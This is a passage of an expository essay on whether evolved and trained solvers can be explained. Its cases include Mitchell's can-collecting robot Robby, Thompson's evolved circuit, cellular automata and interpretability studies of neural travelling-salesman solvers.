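Much of the second step comes from work by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson on how scientists explain complicated systems. Scientists first divide what the system does into simpler tasks that would together produce it. They also divide the system into physical parts, and then try to match the tasks to the parts. In a delivery office, for example, one person might assign orders to districts while others each plan the round for one district. If a planner starts using a worse method, only that district's deliveries suffer, so a manager can predict the effect of the change and trace the problem to that planner. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen worry that with some evolved designs this procedure fails at the start, because what the system does can't be divided into simpler tasks with separate effects.

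The third step claims only that selection can produce such designs, so one clear example would be enough to support it.

### Robby the can collector

Their example is Robby, a simulated robot that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell invented to teach genetic algorithms. Robby collects soda cans on a walled 10 × 10 grid where about half the squares contain a can. It has 200 moves and no memory, and it detects only what is in its own square and the four next to it. Each of these five squares can be empty, hold a can or be a wall, which makes 3⁵ = 243 situations. Robby has seven possible actions, which are to move in one of the four directions, move at random, stay put, or try to pick up a can. A strategy is a list of 243 digits that gives one action for each situation, so there are 7²⁴³ possible strategies.

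Mitchell describes her results in lectures on the teaching site Complexity Explorer. Robby earns 10 points for each can he picks up and loses 5 for each crash into a wall, so he can score at most about 500. She wrote a simple strategy by hand: pick up a can if there is one here, otherwise move to a neighbouring can, otherwise move at random. It averaged 346 points, and the best evolved strategy averaged 486. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen repeated the experiment, the best evolved strategy reached 480 points and a hand-written one 420. *Evolution and Modularity* (Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, 2013), a shorter version of the argument, gives 440 for the hand-written one. The evolved strategy's advantage depends on how good a strategy the person writes.

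Mitchell couldn't tell from the 243 digits why the evolved strategy was better. She found out by running both strategies in many layouts and comparing what they did, as she explains in another lecture on Complexity Explorer. In a cluster of cans, the evolved Robby sometimes leaves the can in its own square and collects a neighbouring one first. The can it left then marks the way back to the rest of the cluster.

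In a simplified case, three cans lie in a row from west to east, with no others nearby, and Robby is on the middle one. Under Mitchell's strategy, Robby picks up the middle can, moves to one side, say west, and picks up that can. The east can is now two squares away, where Robby can't detect it. Under the evolved strategy, Robby moves west without picking up the middle can, picks up the west can, detects the middle one, and goes back to pick it up. Robby then detects the east can and collects that too.

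The rule for "this square is empty and there is a can to the east" brings Robby back. If that rule were "move north" instead, Robby would collect the west can and then move away from the others. The table shows how many of the three cans Robby finds before losing sight of the rest.

| In the middle of the row | Rule says "move east" | Rule says "move north" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the middle can for later | 3 | 1 |
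| Pick up the middle can first | 2 | 2 |

Leaving the can gains one can in the first column and loses one in the second. In a modular design, leaving the can would have about the same effect in both columns. Here, nobody can tell whether it is a good rule without knowing the other rule.

An interaction between two rules is easy enough to follow, but in the full strategy many rules interact. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen examined a very successful Robby from generation 1,500 and found that its marker strategy took slightly different forms in different situations. It was also linked to a way of moving they call the vacuum cleaner. When much of the grid is empty, Robby follows the walls, leaves them when it detects a can, cleans up the area, and returns directly to the south wall to continue its round. Changing a rule that helps with one of these strategies usually affects the other.

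They conclude from this that such a design, in which almost "everything is relevant for everything", is hard to explain for three reasons. First, no particular group of the 243 rules is reserved for the markers or for the wall-following, because selection can favour any use of a rule that raises the score. Second, the strategies interact so strongly that it is nearly impossible to infer the effect of partly changing one of them. Third, the value of each strategy depends heavily on the surroundings, as they found when they added a few walls in random places and the average score collapsed.

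The collapse may have a simpler cause. On the ordinary grid, Robby's own square is never a wall and it never has walls on opposite sides, so only 128 of the 243 situations can occur, and selection never tested the rules for the other 115. An extra wall can leave a gap one square wide, where an untested rule may send Robby into a wall. Since Robby has no memory and nothing around it has changed, it will crash again on every remaining move and lose 5 points each time. The best strategy in the first generation of Mitchell's run got stuck in this way and averaged −81. Following the walls may also stop working when a wall no longer marks the edge of the grid. So a person can give a plausible reason for the failure without tracing how all the rules interact, though only an experiment would show how much of the lost score it accounts for.

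Robby is therefore a good example of a design without separable parts, but a weaker example of one that nobody can understand, because Mitchell explained a large part of its advantage. Still, nobody can predict unaided the score after an arbitrary change to the list.

### When selection produces modular designs

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* gives two reasons why simulated evolution usually ends with non-modular designs: they far outnumber modular ones, and they usually score better. Even if a simulation starts from a modular design, there is almost always some new connection between the modules that raises the score, so the separation soon disappears.

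In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a condition under which evolution does produce modular networks. They evolved networks to compute logical functions and kept changing the goal, but every goal combined the same kinds of sub-goals. Suppose a network receives two pairs of signals, and the goal alternates between reporting whether the signals differ in both pairs and reporting whether they differ in at least one. A network with a separate part for each pair has to change only its last step when the goal changes, while one that mixes the two comparisons may have to change almost everywhere. Evolution was also often considerably faster under goals of this kind.

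Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept this result and tried something similar with Robby, starting with no walls, then adding the outer walls and finally random obstacles. Robby learned faster, but the population often lost its variety too early and never reached the best strategy for the main task. They also stress that their argument is conditional. It shows that selection can produce designs without separable parts, but only experiments can establish how often this happens in nature or in human minds.

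Modularity can also evolve without a changing goal. In simulations reported in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), networks selected for both good performance and few connections were more modular and adapted faster than networks selected for performance alone. Hottung and colleagues' penalty on each line of code may not have the same effect, because the parts of a short program can still depend closely on one another.

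Searches for TSP heuristics usually set the same task throughout the run and score every program by its average tour length. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's argument therefore gives some reason to expect the parts of the resulting programs to depend on one another, unless something else in the search keeps them independent.

### Sorting programs that nobody could explain

The computer scientist Daniel Hillis evolved programs that sort numbers. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, he recalls that they were much more efficient than anything he could write. He could see every line of them, but he couldn't explain why those instructions sorted numbers perfectly.

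A program that sorts four numbers shows what such an explanation would be like. It compares the numbers in two places at a time and swaps them if the larger one comes first. It compares places 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. The first two comparisons find the smaller and larger number of each pair. The next two put the smallest number in place 1 and the largest in place 4, so only the middle two can still be in the wrong order, and the last comparison sorts them. Anyone who knows this can predict that leaving out the last step can leave the middle two numbers in the wrong order.

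A person can also verify that the program works without knowing any of this. There is a theorem that if a program makes a fixed series of such comparisons and correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s, it will sort every list of numbers. There are only 16 lists of 0s and 1s with four places, and 65,536 with 16 places, so a computer can check them all. The check proves that the program sorts, but it doesn't explain why the comparisons come in that order.

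Hillis evolved the test cases along with the programs. When a program was good but not perfect, the tests evolved to expose its faults, which pushed the search towards better programs. The goal changed with the programs' weaknesses, but it wasn't built from fixed sub-goals, so Kashtan and Alon's result gives no reason to expect this method to produce modular programs.

Hillis suggests in the interview that some things may be too complicated to have an understandable explanation. His programs are weak evidence for this, because one person's failure to find an explanation doesn't show that none exists. He does not mention, for example, trying to remove steps one at a time or looking for groups of comparisons that work together. An evolved circuit that engineers took apart as carefully as they could is better evidence.

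### A circuit that depends on its chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson describes the first use of evolution directly on a reconfigurable chip, whose components and connections a computer can reset. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm loaded each candidate into a 10 × 10 corner of a real chip, played it the tones and scored its output. Engineers normally give digital circuits a clock to keep the components in step, but this circuit had none, and the evolved design could use any physical property of the chip. The final circuit did the task almost perfectly with far fewer components than a conventional design would need.

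The evolved circuit worked less well on another chip of the same model, and a change in temperature shifted the frequencies it could distinguish. Engineers later tried to find out how it worked by fixing the output of one cell after another at a constant value. Fixing most cells made no difference. A few cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet fixing them made the output less reliable.

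The engineers divided the remaining circuit into three parts and found that it responds to the length of each input pulse. A pulse lasts half a millisecond for the lower tone and a twentieth of a millisecond for the higher one. Within 20 billionths of a second of the start of a pulse, everything in the circuit seems to stop changing. Yet within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse's end, the output shows how long the pulse was. Some part of the chip must keep track of the time while the circuit seems inactive.

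The researchers never identified the physical process behind the circuit's behaviour. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced it. They went back through the evolutionary run to the earliest ancestor that responded to the tones at all, and found that it differed from its immediate predecessor in a way that didn't show up in the logic diagram. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip.

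The attempt partly succeeded. The engineers could explain how two of the parts turn a small initial difference in the third into a steady output, and they reproduced this in simulation. They could also explain the unconnected cells, which lie next to the paths of important signals and slightly change their timing. Most usefully, they concluded that the circuit is very unlikely to start misbehaving suddenly after working for a long time, which the evolutionary tests were too short to establish. Every pulse returns the circuit to the same state, so small disturbances can't build up.

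Unlike Robby, whose 243 digits contain everything that determines its actions, the circuit depends on something that its description leaves out. Lack of modularity is therefore not the only reason that evolved designs can be hard to explain.

### A rule explained by moving particles

Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das (1998), in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, gave a much fuller explanation of an evolved design. A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all update at once by the same rule. Theirs was a ring of 149 cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depended on its current value and those of the three cells on each side. Seven cells can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so a rule is a list of 128 bits, each giving the next value for one pattern. The task was to turn every cell to 1 if most started as 1, and to 0 if most started as 0.

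An ordinary computer could count the 1s, but each cell in the ring can use the states of at most seven cells at a time. Letting each cell copy the majority of its neighbourhood doesn't work, because blocks of 0s and blocks of 1s form and then stay side by side for ever. There is also a proof that no rule of this kind gets every case right on rings of every size.

Crutchfield and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm 300 times. In 11 runs, the best rules gave the same answer almost every time. In 280 runs, they gave one answer unless the ring contained a long enough block of the other value, which they then spread round the ring. The remaining 9 runs produced more sophisticated rules. The table shows how often one rule of each type was right on random rings of three sizes.

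| Type of rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer almost every time | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Spreads a block | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Moving particles | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The rule that spreads a block looks for eight 0s in a row. Such a block is more likely when most cells are 0, so finding one is some evidence that 0s are the majority. If 0s and 1s are equally likely, about a quarter of rings of 149 cells contain such a block by chance, but about 86% of rings of 999 cells do. A block on the longer ring is therefore very weak evidence, which explains why the rule's accuracy falls almost to 50% there.

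The best rule first turns areas with many 1s into solid 1s and areas with many 0s into solid 0s. A boundary with 1s on the left and 0s on the right stays where it is. At a boundary with 0s on the left and 1s on the right, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s appears and grows in both directions at the same speed, so it crosses the smaller of the two neighbouring areas first. Suppose the ring has settled into a block of 40 0s and a block of 109 1s, and each edge of the checkerboard advances one cell per step. One edge crosses the 0s and reaches the stationary boundary after about 40 steps, long before the other could cross the 1s. Once the block of 0s is gone, the 1s spread over the checkerboard until they fill the ring.

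To make this precise, Crutchfield and colleagues filtered out all the cells that belonged to a regular pattern, leaving only the narrow boundaries between patterns, which they call particles. For most purposes, a short catalogue of the particles and the results of their collisions can replace the list of 128 bits. They used such descriptions to explain the rules' errors and predict their accuracy. Another evolved rule, for example, uses stripes whose edges move at unequal speeds, which makes the comparison of sizes less fair. It was right on only 64.1% of the rings of 999 cells.

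Like Robby's 243 digits, the 128 bits are a flat list in which no single entry contains the strategy. So a design's behaviour can have separable parts even when its written form has none. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen say that explaining Robby would require a level of modular operations between the single moves and the whole strategy. The particles provide such a level because every cell follows the same rule, so a boundary of a given type moves the same way anywhere on the ring. Robby's markers are less uniform, since whether Robby leaves a can in place depends on exactly what surrounds Robby.

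Crutchfield and colleagues also had practical advantages over the engineers who studied the circuit. They could record every cell at every step without disturbing anything, rerun any case exactly, and use a mathematical method to find regular patterns. Their explanation doesn't cover what happens before the initial disorder settles into patterns. But all 300 of their runs ended in strategies that people can describe, which counts against the idea that evolved designs are usually beyond explanation.

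### A person with a computer

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen suggest that designs like Robby's may still be understood if we count a person and a computer together as the one who understands. They admit that only the person can feel that they understand, but on their account understanding depends on whether the pair can answer what-if questions correctly.

A person with a computer could measure the effects of a great many changes to Robby's rules. Only 128 of the rules matter on the ordinary grid, and each could be changed in six ways, so there are 768 changes to a single rule and about 290,000 changes to two rules at once. The computer could test every one. This would refute the claim that nobody can tell what a local change will do, but the person would have to look up each case in another huge table and might learn nothing that helps with a new kind of grid.

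The research on cellular automata suggests a better way to divide the work between people and computers. The computer removed the regular background so that people could see the particles, and people then reasoned about them. Similarly, when Mitchell compared two strategies in many layouts, the computer produced the cases and she noticed the markers. Both times, people learned something they could apply to further cases without running the program again.

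### Tours, populations and evolved code

A finished tour is much easier to analyse than Robby, because its length is the sum of its edge lengths and a person can work out by hand how a 2-opt move would change it. Explaining why a tour is the shortest is harder, because a local change in the distances can affect other parts of the best tour. When the toll on the road A–B made the crossing tour the cheapest, C–D also dropped out of the best tour, although its own cost had not changed. For a large map, the only complete explanation may be a very long proof like Concorde's, which a person can check with a computer but cannot hold in mind. Like the check on a sorting program, the proof may establish the result without giving a reason that anyone could use on another map.

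If two runs are identical except that one tour in the population has a slightly different length, the lottery may pick different parents, and within a few rounds the runs may have few tours in common. Nobody could trace this by hand, but the share of tours that use each edge is easy to follow and could serve as a middle level of description, a little like the particles. This share would explain why the search stopped considering an edge better than why a particular tour won.

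Evolved code can be divided into separate parts whose effects still depend on one another. Hottung and colleagues' heuristic is neatly divided into functions, but its eight ordering rules overlap, so a full test of what each contributes would have to try all 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Yu and colleagues show this dependence more clearly, because they assembled better parts into a worse solver. The modularity argument therefore applies even to readable code, though with seven parts or eight rules the interactions are few enough to measure.

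### Explaining a solver and crediting it with understanding

Whether people understand a solver is a different question from whether the solver understands the problem. People understand exhaustive search completely, but it makes almost no use of what is special about tours. An experienced planner may understand delivery rounds very well although nobody can explain how her brain plans them. Hillis points out that biologists know every nerve cell in a small roundworm and how the cells are connected, but still can't explain how the worm works. Their inability to explain it isn't evidence about whether the worm understands anything.

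Robby's failure among extra walls shows that its strategy doesn't extend to a slightly different task, and anyone can observe this without being able to explain a single rule. With the cellular automata, only the researchers have the explanation. They can say how a longer ring would affect a rule's accuracy and why, but the rule itself has no way to represent the question.

Being easy to explain could still be indirectly connected to adapting well. The modular networks that Clune and colleagues evolved adapted to new conditions more quickly, and separate parts should also make a design easier to explain. But the two don't always go together. Hottung and colleagues' heuristic still worked with four times as many customers, although nobody can fully explain it. The rule of removing crossings is easy to explain, but it gives the wrong answer once the toll on one road is high enough.

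## What would an adequate interpretation of a solver have to show?

An interpretation of a solver is an account, usable by people, of how the solver produces its answers and why they are good. Writing something that sounds like one is easy. Five demands, each usually harder to meet than the one before, help to tell whether an account is any good:

1. Say what each part of the solver computes.
2. Predict its results on new instances, including its failures.
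3. Change parts of the solver and confirm that the results change as predicted.
4. Say why the method suits the problem.
5. Rule out that the account is only a plausible story made up afterwards.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a similar procedure for neural networks, in which researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. They complain that researchers have often skipped the testing and treated hypotheses as conclusions.

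### A rule small enough to work out by hand

Consider an invented rule for building a tour. From the current city c, go to the unvisited city x with the lowest value of

d(c,x) − α·m(x),

where d(c,x) is the distance from c to x, m(x) is the mean distance from x to the other unvisited cities, and α is a fixed number. Crossover produced a rule of this form, with α = 0.2, in an earlier example.

Suppose the cities lie on a line at 0 (the start), 1, −1.5 and 3.6. The table shows the first choice.

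| City | Distance from the start | Mean distance to the other two | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.55 | 1 | −0.275 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.85 | 3.6 | 1.675 |

With α = 0 the rule always goes to the nearest unvisited city. It visits 1, then −1.5 (2.5 away, while 3.6 is 2.6 away), then 3.6, for a tour of length 1 + 2.5 + 5.1 + 3.6 = 12.2. With α = 0.5 it visits −1.5, then 1, then 3.6, for a tour of length 1.5 + 2.5 + 2.6 + 3.6 = 10.2. No tour is shorter, because the cities span 5.1 and a closed route must cover every part of that span at least twice.

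The two terms are easy to describe separately. The first favours near cities, and the second favours cities far from the others. Together, they put a remote city early only if its advantage on the second term outweighs its extra distance, so "take remote cities early" is too simple a summary of the whole rule. In the example, the city at 3.6 has the largest mean distance, but the rule visits it last. From the start, −1.5 is 0.5 further away than 1, and its mean distance is 1.25 greater, so the rule chooses it over 1 when α is above 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. With α = 0.2, the rule would return the tour of 12.2.

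When only two cities are left, each one's mean distance is the distance between them, so their discounts are equal and the rule selects the nearer city. On this map, α therefore affects only the first choice.

The corrected reading makes testable predictions. Moving the city at 3.6 to −3.6 leaves all three distances from the start the same but makes 1 more remote than −1.5, with a mean distance of 3.55 against 2.3. If remoteness drew the rule to −1.5 on the original map, the rule with α = 0.5 should now go to 1 first. It does, with scores of −0.775 for 1, 0.35 for −1.5 and 1.925 for −3.6. The rule can also be changed while the map stays the same. Setting α to 0 on the original map brings back the longer tour, which confirms that the discount caused the improvement.

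Someone who had seen only these two maps might have concluded instead that the rule finishes the shorter side first, because it goes toward the shorter side on both, which is the left on the original map and the right on the altered one. A map with cities at 0, −1, −1.2 and 1.3 distinguishes the two interpretations. Its left side is shorter, but with α = 0.5 the scores are 0.375 for −1, 0.525 for −1.2 and 0.1 for 1.3, so the rule goes right.

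The discount helps because leaving a remote city for later often means making a special trip to reach it. The tour of 12.2 goes to 1, turns back for −1.5 and then has to pass 1 again, so it covers the stretch from 0 to 1 four times. The shorter tour covers that stretch twice, and the two extra crossings account for the whole difference of 2.

But the discount can also cause the same mistake. With cities at 0, 1, −3, 4 and 5, always going to the nearest city gives the route 0, 1, 4, 5, −3, whose length of 16 is the shortest possible. With α = 0.5, the rule also goes to 1 first. The score is then 4 − 3.75 = 0.25 for −3 and 3 − 2 = 1 for 4, so the rule picks the lower score and turns back to −3, giving a tour of 18. On a line, a good route finishes one side before it crosses to the other, and the discount produces such routes only on some maps. This explains both the rule's success and its failure,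 whereas "take remote cities early" explains only the success.

### Features inside a trained network

A neural network contains no formula that a reader could work through like this. In 2025, Narad and colleagues looked for readable parts inside a network that builds tours city by city. They trained the network by reinforcement learning rather than evolving it. It built tours of 100 randomly placed cities, and the training adjusted its weights to make short tours more likely. Its tours ended up about 1% longer than the shortest possible.

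Before choosing a route, the network turns each city into a list of numbers. Each number tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. Narad and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on lists from 100,000 runs of the solver. It learns to convert each list into one four times as long, with at most a tenth of the entries active, from which the original list can be recovered. The hope is that each entry in the longer list, called a feature, will respond to only one thing.

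To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers overlaid ten maps and coloured each city by the feature's value. Some features had high values for cities near the map's boundary, some for cities in dense groups, and some for cities on one side of a dividing line. The project's web page, *Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, also shows a few features under the heading "Unclear / Mysterious".

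The web page has no heading for dense groups and apparently lists those features under "Focus on one spot". Responding to a dense group is different from responding to a spot, because dense groups lie in different places on different random maps. A feature that activates in the same corner of all ten maps responds to position, and would do so even if that corner held only one city. Moving a dense group to another part of the map would show whether a feature responds to density or position.

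Narad and colleagues call their analysis "primarily correlational" and list the causal tests that remain to be done, such as switching a feature off and checking whether the solver's next choice changes. A boundary feature might well guide the route, since the shortest tour in the plane visits the cities on the outer boundary in order. If it does, switching it off should produce more tours that visit those cities out of order. But the feature might also be a by-product of the coordinates and have no influence on the route.

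Researchers also risk reading too much into the plots. Sharkey and colleagues note that when people look at the inputs that most activate a direction in a network's activity, they often find a plausible explanation even if the direction was chosen arbitrarily. Narad and colleagues chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable its features looked, which makes it more likely that some would look meaningful. A good control would mix the plots of features with plots of arbitrary directions and test whether people who don't know which is which find boundaries and groups equally often in both.

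### What a probe can read out

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some fact from another network's internal activity, while that network stays fixed. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026), in *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support*, used probes to ask whether a tour-building network holds information about two what-if questions it was never trained to answer:

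- Which city, if someone removed it, would shorten the best tour most?
- Which edge of the best tour would be the most costly to forbid, for example because a road closes?

The right answers came from the exact solver Concorde, which solved each 100-city map 101 times, once unchanged and once for each possible removal or closure. The table shows how often each method picked the right one of the 100 candidates, on 250 test maps for cities and 100 for edges.

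| Method | City to remove | Edge to forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained solver | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Same kind of probe on an untrained solver | 50.3% | 22.0% |
| Similar model that receives only the map's geometry | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Simple distance rule | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| Quick repair of the optimal tour | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| Probe combined with another method | 65.3% | 73.0% |

The simple rule for cities picks the city farthest from its nearest neighbour, and the simple rule for edges picks the edge with the longest detour through a third city. The quick repair starts from the optimal tour and either cuts the city out or makes the best 2-opt move that removes the edge. The last row combines the probe with the geometry model for cities and with the 2-opt repair for edges.

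The probe for edges did more than twice as well on the trained solver as on the untrained one, so training clearly added something there. The evidence for cities is weaker. The untrained solver, whose weights are random, passes on enough of the map for a powerful probe to work out the answer half the time. The trained solver's lead over the geometry model is about ten maps out of 250, which could well be chance. A linear probe is more informative because it can only take a fixed weighted sum of the solver's internal values, so it can work out little by itself. Its score rose from 15.8% on the untrained solver to 41.3% on the trained one, so training seems to make the information easier to extract.

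None of this shows that the solver uses the information. It builds tours of all the cities, so it never has to decide which one to drop. A program can hold information without using it. Suppose a program following the invented rule calculates m(x) for every city and then multiplies it by α = 0. A probe could read m(x) perfectly from the program's memory, yet the program would build the same tour if random numbers replaced those values. To find out whether a solver uses some information, one has to change that information inside the solver and see whether its choices change.

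### Changing what happens inside the network

In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) did this with three networks that build tours city by city. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used such interventions to explain neural routing solvers' decisions. Two of the networks, AM and POMO, learned by reinforcement learning, and the third, LEHD, learned from solved examples.

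They began with probes. From LEHD's internal activity, a probe could tell which city the network would visit two steps later about 80% of the time. For AM and POMO, accuracy fell sharply after the very next city. This could have been another case of information that a probe can read but the network ignores, so they tested it as follows:

1. At some point in a tour, find LEHD's first and second choices for the next city.
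2. Force it to take the second choice, let it carry on, and note the cities it visits afterwards.
3. Return to the original decision and strengthen the internal signals for the cities two to five steps along that alternative route. Leave the signals for the two competing cities alone.
4. Measure how far LEHD's preference moves towards its second choice.

The preference shifted as expected. Neither changes of the same size in random directions nor changes to cities much further along the route had this effect. So LEHD's next move depends partly on where it would go afterwards, at least over a few steps.

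Another experiment replaced LEHD's internal description of the starting city with that of a city it had already visited. When the substitute lay in nearly the opposite direction from the current city, LEHD tended to visit the remaining cities in reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new order matched the reverse of the original order at 0.54 and the original at 0.39. The same change barely affected POMO, whose new order matched its original at 0.96. LEHD evidently uses the starting city's position to set the direction of its route, which makes sense because the route has to end there.

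Askari and colleagues also offer an explanation of how AM and POMO fail. Both sweep round the map in a fixed direction, AM anticlockwise and POMO clockwise, while moving in and out between the outer and inner cities. A sweep makes some sense because it tends to visit the cities on the outline in order, but on clustered maps it makes the route leave a cluster and return later, which wastes a lot of distance. When they retrained POMO on clustered maps, it made its in-and-out moves inside one cluster before going on to the next, and its tours improved. This fits the explanation, but retraining changes the whole network, so it is a much less precise test than altering a few signals.

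### Evolving programs that imitate a network

Evolution can also be used to interpret solvers. In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models evolve a set of readable programs that together imitate POMO or LEHD. Each program scores the unvisited cities, and a small neural network called the router sets each program's weight at each step.

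On maps of 100 cities, the imitation of POMO chose the same next city as the original about 94% of the time. Always going to the nearest city already matches about 83% of the choices in the good tours that Duan and colleagues analysed, which makes the 94% less impressive. They therefore looked closely at the steps where the imitation skips the nearest city. Two of the programs active at those steps resemble the invented rule. One favours cities far from the centre of the unvisited ones but penalises the distance to get there. The other, named "isolated rescue", favours isolated cities that might need a long detour later.

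One test of whether isolation mattered was to alter maps so that a particular city was less isolated, and to compare the effect with that of control changes. In the version that imitates LEHD, the preference for that city fell in 71% of cases. LEHD's own preference fell in 76%, so the explanation seems to be partly true of the original network too.

On maps of 500 cities, though, the programs imitating POMO found tours nearly 15% shorter than POMO's. That helps if the goal is short tours, but it counts against the programs as an account of POMO, because someone who used them to predict its performance on large maps would miss most of its failure.

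Because the imitation's parts were readable, Duan and colleagues could find the cause of a failure and repair it. On cities in a thin diagonal band, the imitation had a gap of 24.2%, because all its programs favoured nearby cities and none left any for the way back, so the final edge was long. They added penalties for distance and three programs that go out along one side of the band and return along the other, and the gap fell to 7.0%. When they added the same preference to the original network's output, its gap only fell from 38.2% to 36.9%. They acknowledge that their method explains the network's behaviour but not its internal mechanism, and that the router is itself a network that nobody can read.

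### Explanations written by a language model

People can in principle read the formulas that genetic programming produces, but many are too long and deeply nested to understand easily. Xu, Liu and Ong (2025), in *EvoSpeak*, asked ChatGPT to explain some of them in plain language. Their formulas are for factory scheduling, not tours, and are used to choose which machine should take a job and which waiting job a machine should process next.

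Xu and colleagues planned to assess the explanations qualitatively for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the formula, but they show one example of the output and report no test of its fidelity. In that example, ChatGPT wrongly describes one formula as using slack, the time a job can wait before it runs late. Anyone who searches the formula for the variable names will find neither slack nor the due date. The formula combines transport time, processing times, the number of operations left and the state of the queue. ChatGPT offers another formula as an example of how job weights influence the schedule, but part of that formula multiplies a job's weight by a queue length minus itself, which is always zero, so the weight has no effect there.

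ChatGPT also used its analysis to write new formulas, which served as a starting population for further evolution. The final results were significantly better than those of ordinary genetic programming in three of six single-objective scheduling scenarios, and not significantly different in the other three. This doesn't show that ChatGPT's explanations were right, because Xu and colleagues had given it good formulas, and variations on them could have helped even if its account of why they worked was wrong.

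Xu and colleagues used ChatGPT 4.0, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a more fluent model can also produce a more convincing wrong explanation, so explanations would still need testing. For a routing heuristic, one could give people the explanation without the code and ask them to predict the program's choices on new maps. Only the steps where the program passes over the nearest city should count, because guessing the nearest city would get most of the others right. A second group should predict the same program's choices from an explanation of a different program. If they do as well as the first group, the original explanation did not help.

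### What stays hard when the code is readable

The invented rule fits on one line, and anyone can calculate each of its choices. But a reader can't tell from the rule alone which α works best on random maps of 100 cities, or how long the tours will be. Both depend on how the cities on such maps are usually arranged, and on a long series of choices in which every visit changes the mean distances that determine the next one. The practical way to find a good α is to try several values on many maps, but this doesn't explain why the chosen value works well.

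An adequate interpretation does not always have to explain the exact numbers in a heuristic. Hottung and colleagues' heuristic adds a near neighbour with a probability of 60%. If tests showed that it worked about as well with any probability from 40% to 80%, the choice of 60% would be an accident of the search, and an interpretation would only have to explain why adding near neighbours helps at all. If the results got much worse at 50% and 70%, it would also have to explain why 60% works better.

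Shortening the code helps only up to a point. When Duan and colleagues limited each program to very simple operations and removed the programs that mattered least, the imitation of POMO shrank from 537 statements to 51. With the help of a search, its tours were still within 0.6% of POMO's. A person can read 51 statements in a few minutes, but would still have to work out how the programs affect one another, which is the difficulty Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen raised about designs without separable parts. The router, which decides how the programs combine at each step, also stayed as hard to read as before.

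Above all, the code doesn't contain the reason the method suits the problem. That reason is a fact about maps and tours. In the invented example, it was that a closed route on a line covers every stretch at least twice, which isn't stated in the formula. For maps in the plane, the relevant facts are much harder to find, and researchers are still looking for some of them for 2-opt.

### Whether a good interpretation is evidence of understanding

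Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By this definition, a successful interpretation shows that the interpreter understands the solver, but the solver may still not understand the problem, as exhaustive search illustrated.

An interpretation can still provide evidence about the solver, depending on what it finds. For example, the experiments on LEHD show that the network's next move depends on a route it has not yet taken. This is a reason to credit LEHD with a limited kind of planning, which the length of its tours alone would not have justified. Stronger evidence would show that a solver relies on a general fact about tours and stops relying on it where the fact no longer holds. Such a solver would come closer to the principled understanding in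 Beckmann and Queloz's third tier.

An interpreter can easily credit the solver with their own insight. A person who watches the invented rule visit −1.5 before 1 may conclude that it avoids crossing the same stretch twice. It does so on that map, but it cannot detect repeated stretches, and with cities at 0, 1, −3, 4 and 5 it crosses one stretch four times. Anyone who thinks a solver has grasped some principle should look for a map like this one, where following the principle would produce a different tour from following the solver's actual steps.
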